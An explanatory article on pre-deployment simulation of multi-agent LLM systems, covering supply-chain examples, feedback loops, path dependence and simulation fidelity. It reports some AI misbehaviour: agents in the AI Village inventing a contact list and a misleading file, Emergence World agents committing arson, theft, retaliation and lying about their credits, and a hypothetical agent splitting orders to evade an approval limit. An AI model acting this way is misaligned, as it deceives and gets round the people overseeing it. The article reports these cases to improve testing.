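# Simulating multi-agent AI systems before deployment

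## What a multi-agent simulation is

In AI testing, a multi-agent simulation is a trial run of several AI agents that an organisation intends to deploy, acting together in a virtual environment. The environment responds to their actions roughly as the real world would, but without real effects. For example, an agent can place an order without the order reaching a supplier or any money being spent. Engineers use these simulations to find out, before release, how the agents behave when each has to work with what the others have said and done.

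*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, calls simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". The report was published on 29 July 2025 with the support of the Australian government and covers organisations that control every agent involved. It argues that simulation is needed because an agent's decisions depend on what has happened so far, and there are too many possible sequences of events for anyone to try out by hand, one prompt at a time. It does not measure simulation against other methods. The sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that deal with the agents of other organisations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it on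 10 August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. By itself, it only takes in and produces text. An agent is an LLM combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold runs a loop in which the model writes a plan for making progress on its task and picks an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The scaffold carries out the action and gives the result to the model as new text, and the model plans again using that result.

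Besides the loop, the scaffold includes the tools the model may call, the memory that carries over from one step or one day to the next, and the permissions that determine what the agent may do without human approval. The terminology varies. Reid and colleagues used "scaffold" in this broad sense in 2025, but in 2026 they reserved it for tools, memory and the like, and called the part that runs the loop the "harness". *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls all of the surrounding code the harness.

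The loop separates an agent from a plain chatbot, which answers and waits, and from a fixed pipeline of LLM calls, in which a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. It also makes an agent harder to test than a model. A model's answer to a prompt is a single event, whereas an agent's action changes what the agent sees next. (Words like "plan" and "decide" carry no claim about an inner life. Reid and colleagues use them for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them.)

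### Several agents in one system

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. Agents can affect each other through messages, calls from one program to another, or files that several of them read and write. A shared file can influence agents as much as a message can. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts, and every agent that found it took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

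Designers connect agents in a few common ways. In one, an orchestrator agent divides a task into parts, hands them to specialised delegates and assembles the results. The delegates generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all of them are affected. In another, agents work as peers without an orchestrator. They may discuss a shared problem, or each may have its own ongoing job, such as personnel, finance or IT within one company, and contact the others when their jobs overlap. In a chain of handoffs, each agent starts from the previous agent's output. MetaGPT, one of the systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe, imitates a software company in this way. A product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect agent turns them into a design, and engineer agents write code from the design.

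Businesses still rarely connected agents deliberately in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Coding assistants did start worker agents for sub-tasks, and some customer-service systems used a router agent to pass each query to a specialist. In those customer-service systems, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions.

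The standard example, a hypothetical that Reid and colleagues invented in 2025, is therefore a step ahead of common practice. A manufacturer runs its supply chain with four agents. The demand forecasting agent analyses market data and predicts sales, the procurement agent orders raw materials to match, the production planning agent schedules the factory, and the logistics agent arranges shipping and distribution. The forecasting agent looks at a bar chart in a fourth-quarter sales report and misreads 10.5K units of a key product as 105K. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The production planning agent moves workers off other products and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space across three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

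Only the forecasting agent has misread anything. Tested alone with a forecast of 105,000 units, the procurement agent will calculate the materials correctly and pass. The production planning agent receives the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on their way, which seem to support each other but both result from the same misread chart. Whether the error spreads depends on the arrangements between the agents, such as whether anything compares the forecast with last year's orders or whether a rush order of that size needs a manager's approval.

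### Real agents in a virtual world

Reid and colleagues define simulation as modelling "a virtual environment for multiple (real) agents to act upon and observe over time". The agents are real in the sense that the manufacturer runs the same models, with the same instructions and scaffolds, that it will later deploy, along with their communication channels and safeguards. The environment is virtual. When the procurement agent places its rush order, a program standing in for the supplier accepts it, quotes a price and a delivery date, and some simulated days later adds the goods to the stock figures that the other agents consult. Because the environment responds, the effects of the misread chart can unfold in full, and the engineers can see where, if anywhere, an agent or a safeguard stops the error. They can then run the simulation again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a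 working factory.

This assumes that the tester has access to every agent. A company that owns all four does, but if its supplier also uses an agent to take orders, the system includes a fifth agent that the company can neither inspect nor copy. For such cases, Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations concerned test their agents jointly. If that isn't possible, the company can build plausible substitutes for the outside agents and test against those, though Reid and colleagues consider this less valid.

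### Benchmarks, artificial societies and pilots

A question-and-answer benchmark gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the replies. The manufacturer could use one with a thousand bar charts to measure how often the forecasting agent misreads a chart. That rate is useful, but the benchmark doesn't show what the procurement agent does with a misreading, because no answer changes the next question. Reid and colleagues judge that tests of this type generally cannot identify failures between agents, because these failures often need several rounds to appear and spread.

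Experiments with earlier models from the GPT-4 generation only partly support this judgement. van Duijn and colleagues report that models that did well on static tests of social reasoning did not necessarily succeed in SOTOPIA, an environment in which LLM characters pursue social goals in conversation. They also report a study of cooperative games in which models that were better at answering questions about a game tended to play it better. A benchmark can therefore help identify a weak agent early, but it cannot show how that weakness affects the agents around it.

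The word "simulation" also refers to a quite different kind of work, in which LLMs play human beings. Generative Agents (2023) populated a virtual town with 25 characters who kept daily routines, gossiped and, after a user's prompt, organised a Valentine's Day party. OASIS imitates social media with up to a million agents. Researchers use such artificial societies to study, for instance, which measures slow the spread of misinformation. The results are useful only to the extent that the characters behave like people, so van Duijn and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and pre-tests that cannot replace field experiments.

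Much of the machinery is still the same: an environment that tracks its own state, a clock, a memory for each agent, and a record of what passes between them. The lessons from these projects about running LLM agents together therefore carry over. In open-ended runs, a small variation in one agent can change the course of the whole simulation. Agents with assigned roles can also behave in ways the designer did not plan. In AgentVerse, a system that divides problem-solving into set stages, agents began to offer one another help and to conform when their peers criticised them, without being designed to.

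The doubt about human likeness does not apply to the manufacturer's procurement agent, which represents only itself, but it does apply to any model that plays a person in the environment, such as a customer who complains about a late delivery. When LLM characters settle on a social norm, researchers cannot easily tell whether it emerged from their interactions or came from the training data. This matters less to a company about to deploy the same models, because it will encounter the behaviour either way. Some shortcuts that suit a large artificial society do not suit a deployment test. OASIS, for example, does not call a language model for every action of every agent, and a manufacturer that did the same would be replacing part of the system it meant to test.

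Finally, a pilot puts the agents to work on real business at a small scale, under closer supervision than they will have later. Nobody has to model the customers or the suppliers, but mistakes have real consequences. If the manufacturer tries its four agents on one product line and they place a rush order for ten times the necessary materials, it has to pay for them. Reid and colleagues place pilots after simulation in a series of test stages, and they note that the extra human attention may hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back.

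### The older practice

Simulation with agents is much older than language models. *Multi-Agent Systems and Simulation* (Michel, Ferber and Drogoul, 2009), a survey on which the Gradient Institute's definition draws, separates two traditions. One of them, agent-based modelling, uses agents to represent something else, such as an insect colony, a city or a market. It grew out of dissatisfaction with equations that describe a population only as a whole. Vito Volterra's 1926 model, for example, relates the number of sharks to the number of sardines without representing individual animals. An agent-based model gives each animal, household or firm its own rules of behaviour, and the totals result from their interactions. Orcutt took an early step in this direction in 1957, when he proposed microsimulation because the economic models of the day were of little use for studying how government policy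 affected particular households and firms. The artificial societies of LLM characters continue this tradition.

Testing before deployment comes from the other tradition, which studies the agent software itself. Around 1980, a researcher named Smith wanted to try out the Contract Net Protocol, a scheme by which networked computers negotiate over who does which task. Smith built a simulator, CNET, that gave the network problems to solve, including one in which sensors had to maintain a map of vehicle traffic in a virtual area. Deploying real sensors would have been expensive, and unreliable hardware would have made the results harder to interpret. Michel and colleagues list supply-chain management among the fields where developers similarly replace the real setting with a simulated one. The method has changed less than the agents have. A programmer could look up the rules an early agent followed,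 but a language model has no such list, so engineers have to run it to learn what it does.

### How far a result carries

External validity is the degree to which a finding from the simulation also holds in deployment. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that acts greedily in a prisoner's dilemma, a stylised game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other. The same agent may or may not be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources. The manufacturer faces the same problem. A virtual supplier that accepts every order will let the misread figure through, but a real supplier might telephone to ask about a tenfold jump. If the charts in the simulation are cleaner than those in actual sales reports, the error may never occur, and the system will look safer than it is.

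In 2025, Reid and colleagues wrote that simulation may be the best tool available before deployment for examining how a system behaves over time. A year later, Reid and colleagues still saw a wide gap between what simplified simulations evaluate and what happens in use. These statements are compatible because the first only compares simulation with the other methods a company can use before release, and the best of those methods can still produce poor forecasts.

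In rough outline, a team first decides what it wants to learn and how realistic the simulation must be for that. It builds the environment, including the tools and people the agents will deal with, and reproduces the agents with their communication channels and safeguards. It decides how long each run should last and how many runs it needs, then varies the set-up and deliberately introduces faults. It searches the records for outcomes that tests of single agents would have missed. Before deciding whether to release the system, it checks the simulation's predictions against a limited deployment.

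## Why agents must be tested together and over time

The manufacturer's procurement agent can receive the same forecast on two days and place different orders. On the first day, its context holds only the forecast. On the second, it also holds a message from the logistics agent about a late shipment and a note in its own memory that the factory ran out of steel in March. The agent has the same model and instructions on both days, but its history has changed. This effect of past events on how an agent acts in the same present situation is called history-dependence, and it is the first reason to use simulation.

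### From history-dependence to simulation

A language model samples its text, so an agent with a given history could take any of several actions, some more likely than others. Researchers write the probability of action a given history h as p(a | h). A run is a sequence of histories and actions, (h₁, a₁, h₂, a₂, …), as in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). That study also gives a reason to look beyond single actions. It found that a model trained on tasks of many turns did not consistently choose better single steps than it did before training.

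To test one agent alone, someone picks a history, supplies it and looks at the action. A second agent complicates this because it writes part of the history. Let p stand for the procurement agent and q for the production planning agent, and suppose that they take turns and nothing else happens. The probability of a run is then

p(a₁ | h₁) × q(b₁ | h₁, a₁) × p(a₂ | h₁, a₁, b₁) × …

Each action becomes part of the history that all later factors are conditioned on. Testing the procurement agent alone measures p only for histories the tester has written, but in deployment q helps determine which histories occur. If an engineer rewords the planning agent's instructions, p doesn't change, but the procurement agent may now mostly face situations that nobody has tested.

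Messages from another agent can change behaviour a great deal. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played 19,200 games of ten rounds, choosing between two actions in each round. Without messages, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each agent could first send the other a one-sentence, non-binding message, they switched 18.9% of the time, although the payoffs were the same. Messages made play less steady in 5 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing. Two of the four models account for most of the overall drop in switching, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs without messages. Averages alone could hide this pattern completely, because the share of agents choosing each action can stay constant even when every agent alternates.

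A tester cannot write out every possible history in advance. If an agent had just 10 options at each of 80 turns, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real agents write free text, so they have far more than 10 options at each turn.

The number of possible sequences does not by itself justify simulation, since a thousand runs also leave nearly all of the 10⁸⁰ sequences untested. But the agents would practically never produce most of those sequences, and simulation samples the rest in proportion to how often they arise, provided that the simulated environment responds like the real one. Nobody has to guess what the planning agent will write in week six, because the agent writes it during the run. Simulation can still miss rare events. A history that arises once in ten thousand runs has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a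 thousand.

### A loop of reasonable margins

Two agents that each work correctly alone can fail as a system. In an invented example, a procurement agent reads the last order in a shared file and adds 10% in case a delivery falls short. A planning agent reads the new figure, takes it as current demand and adds another 10%. Tested alone with an order of 100 units, each agent returns 110, as instructed, and passes.

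Starting from a forecast of 100 units, the two agents together produce orders of 110, 121, 133 and so on, or 100 × 1.1ⁿ after n exchanges. The order has doubled by the eighth exchange, and it reaches 1,083 units after 25 and 11,739 after 50. The fault is that each agent adds its margin to the last order. It should add the margin to the original forecast, which would keep every order at 110. Neither agent has misread anything or broken a rule. A test of one agent with one input cannot distinguish the two methods, because the last order and the forecast are still the same number.

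A related pattern in supply chains is the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. Management teachers have demonstrated it since the 1960s with the Beer Game. In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next one up. The players are not allowed to talk to each other, only the retailer sees customer demand, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

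In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an LLM agent in each of the four positions and ran the 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand. When all four agents used Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. A slightly oversized order changes the stock and the backlog, which then affect the next order. With GPT-5 mini, the average total cost of a game was 3,927, while the worst of the 30 runs cost 8,644.

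Long and colleagues sampled each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This should have removed the variation if random errors had caused it, but the variation persisted. They attribute it to the way the model manages stock, for example by overreacting to a backlog or failing to count goods already on their way.

People would not necessarily do better. GPT-5 mini's average cost was a third lower than that of student teams who played under the same conditions. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip effect in teams of LLM agents, but with much less variation in orders than in studies of human players. The delays and missing information produce the effect in both human and LLM teams, so a test has to include them.

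### The same rules, different results

Every run of the order loop ends in the same place, but runs of a second example, Pólya's urn, can end in different places. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, two of the three balls are then red, so the next draw gives red with probability 2/3. The probability that the first two draws are both red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

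The pattern holds for any number of draws. A particular order of k reds and n − k blacks has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 draws, 3 reds are exactly as likely as 50.

Within any one run, the share of red balls settles down, since the thousandth ball moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and it will settle somewhere else in the next run. The average over many runs is 50%, but few runs end near that. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. This is called path dependence, because the outcome depends on what happens first even though the rules are the same in each run.

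A procurement agent could behave like the urn if it chose between two equally good suppliers in proportion to the past orders from each in its memory. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) discusses a simple model of recommendations in which feedback weaker than proportional evens out the shares of two items, while feedback stronger than proportional eventually leaves only one in use.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row which of two peers should get a task. Over 30 runs, the LLM agents tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs that was the worse peer. A standard algorithm that occasionally retries the less familiar option mostly settled on the better peer.

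In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested path dependence on a larger scale with 13 models. Agents took turns to pick 4 of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide whether to recommend them. Agents in only some populations saw how many recommendations each song already had. For each model, eight parallel populations of 720 agents saw these counts, and eight more also saw the songs sorted by count.

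When agents could not see how often others had chosen each song, two random halves of a population gave almost the same shares to each song. When they could see these counts, the songs' shares diverged between parallel worlds for all 13 models. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal (its appeal to agents who had seen no counts) did, again for all 13. In the human experiment that served as the template, 15 of 16 worlds moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in their second half. The LLM worlds with sorted lists showed almost no such correction on average.

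More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so the effect may be weaker in the models companies deploy now. The agents also exchanged no messages and faced no consequences for a bad recommendation. A procurement agent with a poor supplier would at least see late deliveries.

### Drift and sensitivity to small differences

Testers can easily confuse path dependence with gradual drift, which is steady movement in one direction within a run. The order loop shows only drift. Every run follows the same curve, so testers learn nothing new by repeating the run, but they do by making it longer. The urn has no built-in direction, and testers learn less from one long run than from many separate ones.

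*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives the standard definition of sensitivity to small differences. A system is sensitive if there is some fixed distance such that, arbitrarily close to any starting point, there is another whose path is at least that far from the first path at some later step. The simplest example is repeatedly multiplying a number by a constant greater than 1, as the order loop does. If the first order is 101 units instead of 100, the gap after 50 exchanges is about 117 units. A system that is sensitive in this sense can still be predictable. In the order loop, the gap is still 1% of the order, and anyone who knows the first order can work out the last.

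With language models, small differences are harder to follow because they affect wording. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agents and found that they typically diverged within the first few tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. After the first different token, each run is continuing a different text. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on one programming task matched for 93 tokens and then diverged, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

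Many of these differences are harmless. Two differently worded orders for 110 units have the same effect on the factory, so it makes more sense to compare quantities and outcomes than text. A change in phrasing is worrying when it leads another agent to act differently. That can happen at any point in a run, unlike in the urn, where one ball hardly matters after a thousand draws.

### Five worlds in Emergence World

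*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, May 2026) shows all this with full-scale agents over a longer period. The researchers ran five copies of a virtual town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns had the same roles, rules, starting resources and tools, and differed only in the model behind the agents. Four towns used one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

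The agents could move between more than 40 locations and had over 120 tools and memories that lasted throughout the run. They could propose laws, which needed 70% approval to pass. Their energy fell constantly, they needed credits to restore it, and they died if it reached zero. Punching, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings were possible but illegal.

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own post about the study.

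| Model behind the agents | Alive at the end, of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive. They would have scored well on a test that measured only rule-breaking.

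The mixed world is the most relevant to testing agents together, because the same models behaved differently there. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and the rate for GPT-5-mini agents barely changed. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%, or three violations in 8,168 actions.

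All three violations by Claude agents in the mixed world came from one agent, Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoided. In the Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent takes on the norms of those around it.

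A simpler possible explanation, in the earlier notation, is that p(a | h) was the same in both worlds and only h differed. Nobody committed arson in the Claude world, so there was no chance to observe how a Claude agent responds to an arsonist. Under either explanation, a company that tested Claude agents only with one another would have missed the behaviour.

The length of the run also matters. Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had clearly separated within the first week, which suggests that a short run is enough to tell a stable system from a collapsing one. But a one-week run would have missed Kade's retaliation and every case of deception that an automated classifier flagged in the Claude world, where agents began on the tenth day to ask for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

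Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found that the general character of each world was consistent, but the exact values varied. These figures come from one representative run per world, so the broad contrast between the worlds is more reliable than any single rate. For instance, Kade's three violations were part of one episode of revenge, so they are closer to one event than to three.

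The counts are uncertain because the paper's breakdown of the mixed world adds up to 237 violations, while the company reports 352. The rates are also hard to compare because the three Grok agents in the mixed world held three of the ten roles, and some roles lead to more trouble than others. Flora and one other Gemini agent committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed only three.

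The town was also designed to produce drama. The instructions listed punching as a way to gain influence, though they also described violence as a crime, and the "conflict mediator" was instructed to use physical confrontations to create real stakes. The results are therefore not a good reason to expect arson from an agent doing ordinary work such as procurement. The models were mostly cheaper variants, and the study's publisher, Emergence, has a commercial interest in the subject. It builds agents and the software that coordinates them for companies, according to Verdict, a business technology site. Its chief executive used the results to argue that such systems need an additional safety layer based on mathematical proof.

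### When a short test is enough

Other research suggests that many failures are present from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 LLM characters the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Depending on the model and how strictly another LLM judged the conversations, between 47.5% and 67.9% of the characters did not express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Only 0.8% to 6.4% changed substantially after that, so testing two conversations would have exposed most of the failures.

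The study probably understates drift somewhat. Each character averaged about six conversations, and the study compared the first two with the full set, which includes those two. The characters also only talked, so nothing they said changed their circumstances the way an order changes a stock level. Even so, the result is a good argument against starting with a long simulation, because there is little point in simulating thirty more days if an agent ignores its instructions on the first.

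The group as a whole became less accurate even when individual characters drifted little. Characters with traditional values and a strong concern for security made up 10.3% of the group as assigned, but between 18.4% and 39.2% by the end, depending on the model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave in chat by having it write the next reply in real conversations from an earlier model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But even the single-turn tests included interaction over time, because each began with a real history, often several turns long. OpenAI had many such histories from a very similar product. A manufacturer connecting four agents for the first time has none, and the histories its agents will face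 depend on how the agents behave. Williams and colleagues also note that a single turn may not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs of single agents on 19 tasks. The agents reliably called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools, and runs that diverged tended to do so early. A brief test can therefore show fairly well whether a procurement agent checks the stock before it orders. It shows less about the order quantity, which is one of the details that vary and which grows in the order loop.

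A short test is enough if each task starts from a clean context, the agent's output does not return to it as input, and any mistake would be visible immediately. A tool that reads sales charts and gives each figure to a person meets these conditions. When agents pass a task down a chain and each acts only once, the test must include all of them but only needs to last for one pass through the chain.

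A short test can reveal even a feedback loop if the tester is looking for one. Two exchanges between the ordering agents turn 100 units into 121, and the steady growth matters more than the amount. Longer runs are necessary when agents keep memories, when decisions have delayed effects, or when nobody knows where the loops are.

### What other methods do better

Testing an agent alone is the better way to measure how often it makes a particular mistake. Suppose the forecasting agent misreads one chart in 500. Testing it on 10,000 charts would take little time and produce around 20 misreadings, enough for a reasonable estimate. If the agent reads one chart per simulated quarter, a simulation would need 10,000 quarters to produce as many, with three other agents also running. Single-agent tests also make it easier to tell which agent is at fault, because the input is known to be correct.

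Mathematical proof is better than simulation when the question is whether something can ever happen. If the company's software rejects any order above 200 units, an engineer can try to prove that every route to the supplier passes through this check and that the check works. The proof does not depend on the agent's behaviour, so it covers all 10⁸⁰ histories, including those too rare for any simulation to reach. Emergence World used similar checks for some tools. For example, a vote that required an agent to be at the town hall failed if the agent was elsewhere, whatever the agent wrote.

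A proof can show only that a system obeys the limits someone thought to write down. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer that requires approval for any order over $10,000, so its inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The agent never breaks the limit, but the limit doesn't restrain its spending. A simulation could have revealed that the company needed a limit on total spending instead.

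A limit also doesn't ensure that agents behave sensibly within it. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget for its orders. With Llama 4 Maverick, this cut average costs by 41%, but the variation between runs fell only from 46% to 37% of the mean. In the invented order loop, a cap of 200 units would stop the growth at the eighth exchange but could leave the company buying nearly twice what it needs every time.

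A small live pilot is the best way to learn how the outside world responds, such as how long a supplier takes to answer a rush order or whether warehouse staff follow the logistics agent's schedule. A simulation can only assume these things until someone measures them. But a pilot gives only one run, in real time. If the 25-week Beer Game with GPT-5 mini had been a real pilot, the company would have waited almost six months for one cost figure, without knowing whether that run was typical or the one that cost more than twice the average.

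## Choosing how realistic the simulation should be

Fidelity is how closely a part of the simulation matches its counterpart in the planned deployment. Designers must choose it separately for each part, because a simulation can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. For example, a simulated supplier can quote realistic prices, accurate to the cent, but accept absurd orders that a real supplier would refuse. At least six quantities can vary separately.

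One aspect of realism is how detailed the simulated world is, including which parts of it react to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent orders stock for the surge, the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and customers stop buying. If a simulation read demand from a fixed file, customers would keep buying at any price and the retailer would appear to make large profits. A rule linking demand to price would correct this error, but adding thousands of realistic products would not.

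Realism also depends on the size of the action space, the set of things an agent can do. A procurement agent that can only choose how much to order cannot pick the wrong tool, so the test may miss a weakness that appears once the agent has many tools. The form of the inputs matters too. If a forecasting agent receives sales figures as typed numbers, the test cannot show whether it would misread them in a bar chart.

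The remaining quantities are the time scale, the number and variety of agents, and the realism of any simulated people. A simulation can be realistic in one of these and not in another. OASIS, for example, has a very large number of agents, while the Beer Game has only four but includes the delays that produce the bullwhip effect.

### A game with a known best score

The simplest simulations are games that track a few numbers. In GovSim, a resource-sharing game from 2024, LLM agents (usually five) fish in the same lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months. In the original version, the agents talk between harvests.

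Anyone can work out a good result in advance. If five agents take 10 tons each a month, they leave 50 tons, and the stock grows back to 100. Each agent can catch 120 tons in a year this way and leave the lake full. If each takes 11 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth harvest empties the lake, with each agent having caught a total of 39 tons.

This benchmark reveals small failures that survival alone would not show. In *Kant-Q* (2026), which trained simple learning algorithms on the fishery, one group kept the lake alive for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average, but the agents shared the fish unequally and took more than a sustainable share in 16% of their monthly harvests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates what a central planner could achieve in a similar game. If the planner could have sustained the resource but the agents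 did not, their decisions caused the collapse.

GovSim tests whether agents hold back when restraint brings later benefits. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. The game takes little compute, since five agents make only 60 harvest decisions in a full run, and researchers can easily change one feature at a time. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents and the network connecting them.

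The game leaves out most of what makes a company's agents different from each other. All the fishers have the same role and rights, while the manufacturer's agents have different jobs, tools and information, so a model that overfishes in the game may still order steel sensibly. Reid and colleagues consider such games a reasonable first step, but point out that the games' designers built them for research, not for testing particular systems.

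A team can make one part of the game more realistic without changing the rest. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) kept the fishery but let five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could punish large catches or remove a member. In some versions, fishing alone could not support all five agents. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing someone, but almost always rejected these rules in the vote. The original game had an equally realistic lake but could not have revealed this behavior.

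### A world told in text

Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, replaces most of the fixed rules with a component called the game master, named after the storyteller in games like Dungeons & Dragons. An agent writes in plain English what it wants to do, and the game master decides what happens and tells each agent what it can observe. The procurement agent could ask a steel supplier for a discount and hint that it might go elsewhere, even if no programmer had thought of that tactic.

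A narrator can lose track of facts. To address this, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer choose "grounded variables", such as each agent's money, that the game master must record and check. The game master can then reject a payment that an agent cannot afford. A later version of the system, described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), lets designers build the game master from any mixture of ordinary code and LLM calls. For example, the designer could set stock levels in code and leave the supplier's replies to the narrator. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used this kind of control to keep simulated psychology experiments within a fixed procedure while the participants described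 their actions freely.

The 2025 paper also argues that one scenario cannot serve fair evaluation, good storytelling and realistic modelling equally well. For example, having the narrator bankrupt the steel supplier at the most dramatic moment would improve the story but make the scenario a worse test of the procurement agent.

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference used such worlds to test AI agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that built agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike, and forming an alliance between two villages. The average score in unfamiliar scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each skill a scenario called for, such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination.

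All the agents used Gemma 2 9B, a small model that the organisers chose partly for its cost, so the scores are little guide to how today's stronger models would perform. Several participants reported much higher scores on the development scenarios than on the final ones, possibly because they had fitted their agents too closely to the development scenarios. A company that keeps adjusting its agents against the same few narrated suppliers runs the same risk.

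Narration is quick to set up, but the game master's LLM calls add expense and another source of error. Narration also hides failures to use software correctly. If an agent writes "I order 105,000 units" and the narrator replies that the goods are on their way, the exchange doesn't show whether the agent can fill in the purchasing form or whether a real supplier would accept the order.

### Working tools and copies of real systems

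A simulation that tests how agents use software needs working tools. Concordia can represent an app through narration, a mock-up, or a connection to the real service (Vezhnevets et al., 2023). Emergence World, the virtual town, is a large example of an invented world with working tools.

For the manufacturer, a mock-up could include a stock database, a purchasing tool and a shared calendar. It would show whether the agents choose the right tool, enter the right quantity and cope with the consequences weeks later. Programmers have to write each tool and keep the data behind it consistent. Testers would mainly miss ways the real software behaves differently, such as a purchasing system that sometimes times out after placing the order. The next section covers measurements of such differences.

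For more realism, the company can run its own purchasing software in a sandbox, an isolated copy with no connection to real suppliers or bank accounts. This shows whether the agents can work with the company's actual permissions, forms and badly labelled spreadsheets. Reid and colleagues place sandboxed tests between simpler simulations and a pilot.

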